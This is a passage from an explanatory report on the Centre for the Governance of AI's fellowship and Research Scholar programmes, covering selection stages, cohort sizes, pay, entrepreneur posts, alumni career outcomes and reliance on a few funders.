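GovAI also expanded its list of past projects to include a training programme for policymakers and the building of internal software and automations for an organisation's workflows. By the summer 2027 round, it had named further partners, among them Longview Philanthropy, the Safe AI Forum and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). The last of these is GovAI's largest historical funder, so a fellow can end up working on one of its projects. This is a milder problem than company money would be, but the 2021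 conflict-of-interest policy was written with researchers in mind, and a fellow hoping for a job at a foundation has their own reasons to please it.

The line between the tracks was hard to draw. GovAI had listed policy memos, a form of policy research, as applied work. For summer 2027, it directed anyone who wanted to do policy research or explain research to policymakers to the Research Track, because its researchers "do their own policy engagement". But it still listed policy engagement professionals among the people in demand for applied roles. In practice, the choice of track seems to depend on whether a candidate wants research to be a main part of their job after the fellowship.

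### Larger cohorts and their projects

The UK cohorts grew as the programmes multiplied. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the work of 36 fellows, as many as GovAI hosted in all of 2024. The *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) has 38 project panels, and the report on the Washington cohort that autumn has 13. If each panel represents one fellow, as in the later reports, these two cohorts had 51 fellows between them. GovAI had planned more than 60 places for 2025, and a winter cohort of ten would have brought the year's total to 61. The *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers 16 people, fewer than the 20 or so in GovAI's job advertisement.

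GovAI presented these cohorts' research projects as panels without links to finished papers, so they are much harder to trace to publication than Bernardi's 2024 paper, which GovAI singled out in its annual report. Publication is also an incomplete measure of the fellows' work. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* allows for a report, white paper, journal article, newspaper opinion piece or blog post, and a journal article begun in January can easily take more than a year to appear. The results of the applied projects are even less likely to be public, since an organisation has no reason to publish its new workflow or brand strategy.

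### How GovAI chooses fellows

The fullest recent account of selection is the one for winter 2027, and it is the same for London and Washington. GovAI counts three stages, but candidates face four tasks:

1. They send a written application. The deadline for the UK research places was 12 July 2026, according to GovAI.
2. If GovAI selects them, they take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes.
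3. Those who go through do a paid work test from home. GovAI planned to send out the invitations in August.
4. The last candidates have a remote interview in September, and GovAI checks their references. It expected to announce its decisions in October, about three months before the start.

Some candidates may also face background or sanctions checks, depending on the role and the law. The written application, work test and interview date from the Oxford years. The automated test first appeared in the call for winter 2026, when GovAI said it would contact selected candidates about it shortly after they applied.

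GovAI gave no reason for adding the test, but the 9,700 applications in 2024 would justify it. Staff have to mark a work test and GovAI has to pay for it, while a computer can score thousands of short tests at little cost. The weakness is that GovAI now uses the same kind of test for very different jobs. Abstract reasoning is plausibly relevant to research, and GovAI lists strong reasoning among the qualities it values most in research candidates. But applied candidates take the test too, and abstract reasoning is much less relevant to running events or raising money. GovAI has not published the pass mark or the weight it gives to the result, so a good event organiser cannot tell how much a poor score would matter.

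The later stages can partly correct for this because the criteria differ between the tracks. GovAI judges research candidates on the quality of their research, as it did in Oxford, and applied candidates on their ability to perform "at the highest level" in their own line of work.

The Washington programme took a little longer to adopt this pattern. Its first round had only a work test of less than half an hour. For summer 2026, GovAI announced four stages but listed only three: a written application, a reasoning assessment, and interviews with reference checks. The missing stage was probably the work test, which is included in the call for applications for the following winter.

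GovAI moved its application deadline earlier for summer 2027. Applications for summer 2026 were still open at the start of January 2026, but the deadline for summer 2027 was 22 November 2026 for both London tracks and for Washington. All three were closed by early December. If GovAI also makes its decisions earlier, candidates who need a visa or have to give notice at work may gain several weeks.

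## One-year posts and the careers of former fellows

One option for fellows who want to stay in AI governance after their three months is GovAI's one-year Research Scholar position, which GovAI probably first offered in 2022. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), one member of the first cohort of Scholars went on to head a major workstream at RAND, an American policy research organisation. This was almost certainly Heim, who worked on GovAI's staff between the two posts, which suggests that he became a Scholar before 2023.

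GovAI at first used the post partly for people who weren't yet ready for a staff research job. In *Research Fellows*, an undated call for staff researchers from the Oxford years, it said it might offer a year as a Research Scholar to promising people without enough experience for the staff job. (A Research Fellow at GovAI is a staff member on a renewable two-year contract, not a participant in the three-month fellowship.) GovAI was also taking direct applications for the Scholar post, on a general and a policy track.

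### A year as a Research Scholar

Scholars can do policy research, social science or technical research, advise policymakers, or run a practical project. GovAI's *Research Scholar (General)* dates from early 2024 at the latest, since it names Bluemke as Research Manager. By then Scholars had produced a report on open-source AI, worked part-time inside the British government and started an organisation for international dialogues. Ben Clifford, a Scholar in 2024 who had founded a start-up and run sales teams, was project manager for an international scientific report on AI safety involving thirty countries. GovAI also arranged secondments to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic and policy research.

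In 2024 GovAI advertised several specialisms through a single application form. *Research Scholar (Technical Research)* (2024) had a deadline of 7 July and was open to people in Oxford, London or Washington, or working remotely. GovAI wanted people who could work out, for example, whether a shortage of data will slow AI progress, or whether anyone can monitor the use of computing power without invading privacy. It said that most AI governance researchers lacked the technical expertise to answer such questions. *Research Scholar (US Policy)*, an undated listing from On Think Tanks, was for someone based in Washington.

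Pay was typically £60,000 to £75,000 a year in Oxford and $85,000 to $115,000 in Washington. GovAI raised the British range to £75,000 to £90,000 for the round it held while preparing to move to London (GovAI's *Research Scholar*). For 2026 it first advertised a British maximum of £95,000 and a Washington range of $100,000 to $150,000 (GovAI's *Research Scholar*), then raised the British maximum to £103,500 in the advertisement it posted on 21 July (GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026)). The midpoint of the British range and the fellowship stipend both rose by about a third in two years.

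| | Three-month fellowship in the UK | Research Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 weeks | 12 months, not renewable |
| Pay in 2024 | £9,000 in total | £60,000 to £75,000 a year in Oxford |
| Pay in 2026 | £12,000 in total | £75,000 to £103,500 a year in London |
| Place | In person | London or Washington preferred, elsewhere possible |
| Work | Usually one project | Several projects, a secondment or a new organisation |
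| Experience | Open to people new to the field | Some familiarity with AI governance and expertise in a relevant area |

Fellows in 2026 were paid at a rate of about £48,000 a year, and even the lowest typical Scholar salary was more than 50% higher. Scholars also have more independence, though they still meet a supervisor every week or two. By 2024 a slight majority of Scholars had chosen to live outside the UK. Neither post requires a degree, but Scholars tend to arrive with more experience. The nine that GovAI listed in May 2024 included a former American diplomat, a former adviser at the British Treasury and a lawyer who had clerked at the Supreme Court of Canada.

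It is unclear how many fellows went on to become Scholars. Heim is the only well-documented case, and there are now too few places for the move to be common. In its annual report, GovAI says it took on 11 new Scholars in 2025 and gives two totals for that year's fellows, 74 and 81. Even if all 11 Scholars had been former fellows, only about one fellow in seven could have had a place. Moving from fellow to Scholar has also got harder, because the total number of Scholars rose only from 14 to 15 between 2024 and 2025 while the fellowship more than doubled. GovAI planned for 18 to 20 Scholars and about 100 fellows in 2026.

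Scholars cannot renew their contracts, but they can apply for staff posts, and GovAI kept three on as Research Fellows in 2025. One was John Halstead, a political philosopher who, as a Scholar, had studied the misuse of AI. He now leads the team that works out how people might use AI for attacks, including on the electrical grid. Other Scholars left for the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft.

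### Entrepreneurs in residence

Some Scholars had spent their year starting organisations, and in July 2026 GovAI created a post solely for that purpose. The post, described in GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), comes with a salary for 12 months, typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. Partner funders, whom GovAI does not name, add about $150,000 to develop and test the idea. GovAI also introduces entrepreneurs to donors and possible co-founders, and can help a new charity find a fiscal sponsor of the kind GovAI once had.

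The new organisation can be a charity or a company, and GovAI takes no share in it. GovAI suggests ideas such as a body that writes early voluntary safety standards for companies, and a scheme to place security engineers in hospitals and water systems. An entrepreneur can also start a project inside an existing organisation, or decide after testing an idea not to launch it. Allowing them not to launch is sensible, because someone with a year's salary and seed money might otherwise feel obliged to launch a weak idea. The $150,000 in seed money would not pay staff for long, since it is less than the top Washington salary for the entrepreneur's own post. Nobody could have completed a full year by December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

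GovAI created the post because it thought AI governance had too few organisations to do all the important work. As evidence that its alumni could fill the gap, it named two organisations they had launched. The Safe AI Forum convenes international dialogues on AI safety. Trajectory Labs builds safety tests for the leading AI companies, along with the practice tasks on which AI systems learn by trial and error.

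### Where fellows went next

Former fellows have gone on to work in government, think tanks, AI companies and universities. According to GovAI, those who finished in 2024 went to employers including the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind, think tanks and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some of the following year's fellows went to Anthropic, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Law and AI. Earlier fellows had joined OpenAI or universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford (GovAI).

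Individual careers give a better idea of what a fellowship can lead to. GovAI's favourite example is Heim, whom it calls "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts". He arrived with limited experience, and about two years later policymakers in Britain and the United States were regularly asking for his advice, which is probably a faster rise than most fellows have had.

Bernardi's path was more gradual. In his next fellowship, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024, he explored new approaches to cyber defence, according to IAPS. That same year he was a mentor at ERA, another research fellowship (ERA's *2024 Mentors*). His move from fellow to mentor within months suggests that the field was short of experienced people.

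Calvin Duff came to GovAI much later in his career. He had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, part of it in Hong Kong, and had trained in Cantonese and written Chinese. As a Winter Fellow he applied his knowledge of China to a new subject, studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He then became a senior fellow at IAPS, according to its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Like Bernardi, he moved to another fellowship rather than a permanent job.

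### How many stayed in the field

GovAI chooses which successful alumni to name, so those examples are weak evidence. Its estimate that about 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship is more useful. GovAI says the rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. For a cohort the size of 2024's, 60 per cent would mean about 22 fellows in such roles and 14 elsewhere. GovAI did not say how many people or which years the estimate covers. It has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it may be able to publish complete counts, but none has turned up so far.

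The main outside study is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI's. It estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni across all nine still work in AI safety. The analyst produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and a subjective judgement of what counted as AI safety, and advised readers to treat it as a rough indication. It is probably too high, because the profiles came from people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to do so.

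The analyst estimated that the profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni, but coverage of GovAI's fellows was probably better. GovAI had 12 fellows in 2019 and 2020, and its figures for 2022 to 2025 add up to between 146 and 153 more, depending on which total for 2025 is right. The 118 profiles would be a little under three-quarters of these fellows, though there is no count for 2021. Even so, GovAI's 60 per cent is the safer figure for its own fellowship, because it is based on a stricter definition of success and a fixed point in time. The two figures are compatible, since someone in technical AI safety or a temporary post could count towards the 80 per cent but not the 60.

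Of the 118 people from GovAI in the same data, 15 had done another of these fellowships before and 12 did one afterwards. There were nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, in either direction, and 13 between GovAI and ERA. The analyst thought repeat fellowships were not very efficient. One reader compared them to the several internships a student might do before graduating, which seems fair for someone like Duff who is changing careers. It is less reassuring if people repeat fellowships because there are too few permanent jobs, and the data cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

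### Would they have got there anyway?

None of these figures measures how much difference the fellowship made. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and accepted fewer than one in 200. People who get through such a selective process would often have found good jobs without the three-month fellowship.

In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. GovAI gave no response rate or number of respondents. People who benefited are more likely to answer, and it is hard to judge what one would have done otherwise. Future impact is especially hard to estimate because respondents have to compare two futures that have not happened. It is easier to believe that the fellowship sped up some careers by a year. Alumni also credited GovAI with widening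 their professional networks, and an introduction to the right employer can save someone months of searching.

The evidence for the part-time policy course is weaker. Sixteen people completed the 2025 round, and 90 per cent of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. That is a good sign about the teaching, but it does not measure their later work.

A fairer test would compare fellows with the applicants GovAI came closest to accepting. If the two groups had similar jobs two years later, the fellowship would mostly be selecting people who were going to succeed anyway. GovAI has the applications needed for this, but no such comparison, independent evaluation or funder's assessment of the results seems to be public. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* does not answer the question either, and its analyst was looking for collaborators to study it.

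### The route into AI companies

Some people object more to where former fellows work than to how many stay in the field. Donors pay for the fellowship so that society will manage advanced AI better, and some fellows then join the companies that build it. In the discussion of the alumni data, one reader asked how many alumni worked for these companies and in which roles. The analyst estimated 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people across the nine programmes, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. The reader wanted safety staff counted separately instead of left out, since people disagree about whether safety work at these companies does good on balance.

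GovAI names the companies its alumni join, but its annual reports do not give the share who join them or the jobs they do. Some of its own staff have also left for companies, including Bluemke, who built up the fellowship and went to Anthropic. GovAI would not regard these moves as a failure, because it wants to help companies as well as governments make better decisions, and its researchers advise companies on their safety policies. That reasoning is reasonable for a fellow who goes on to write such a policy but less convincing for one who makes a company's systems more capable, and without figures on roles nobody can tell how often the latter happens.

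Trajectory Labs is a harder case. Safety tests help a company find dangerous behaviour, but developers can also use practice tasks to make their systems more capable. GovAI listed an organisation of this kind among its Scholars' achievements in a later version of the Research Scholar call. Its policy of refusing company donations, which came out of the 2021 debate over conflicts of interest, does not cover what its alumni sell to those companies.

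### Dependence on a few funders

GovAI has acknowledged that it relies on a small number of donors. In spring 2024 it expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for the next two years. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, also sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. If Open Philanthropy lost interest, GovAI would probably have to cut the fellowship, however many people applied. As with company money, the hope of a grant can influence which projects people propose.

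GovAI has responded by looking for more donors. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and was still planning to when it wrote its report for that year. Its costs rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025, which made a large funder harder to replace. For 2025, GovAI listed as funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors on giving platforms. The first two were already on its list for 2021 (GovAI).
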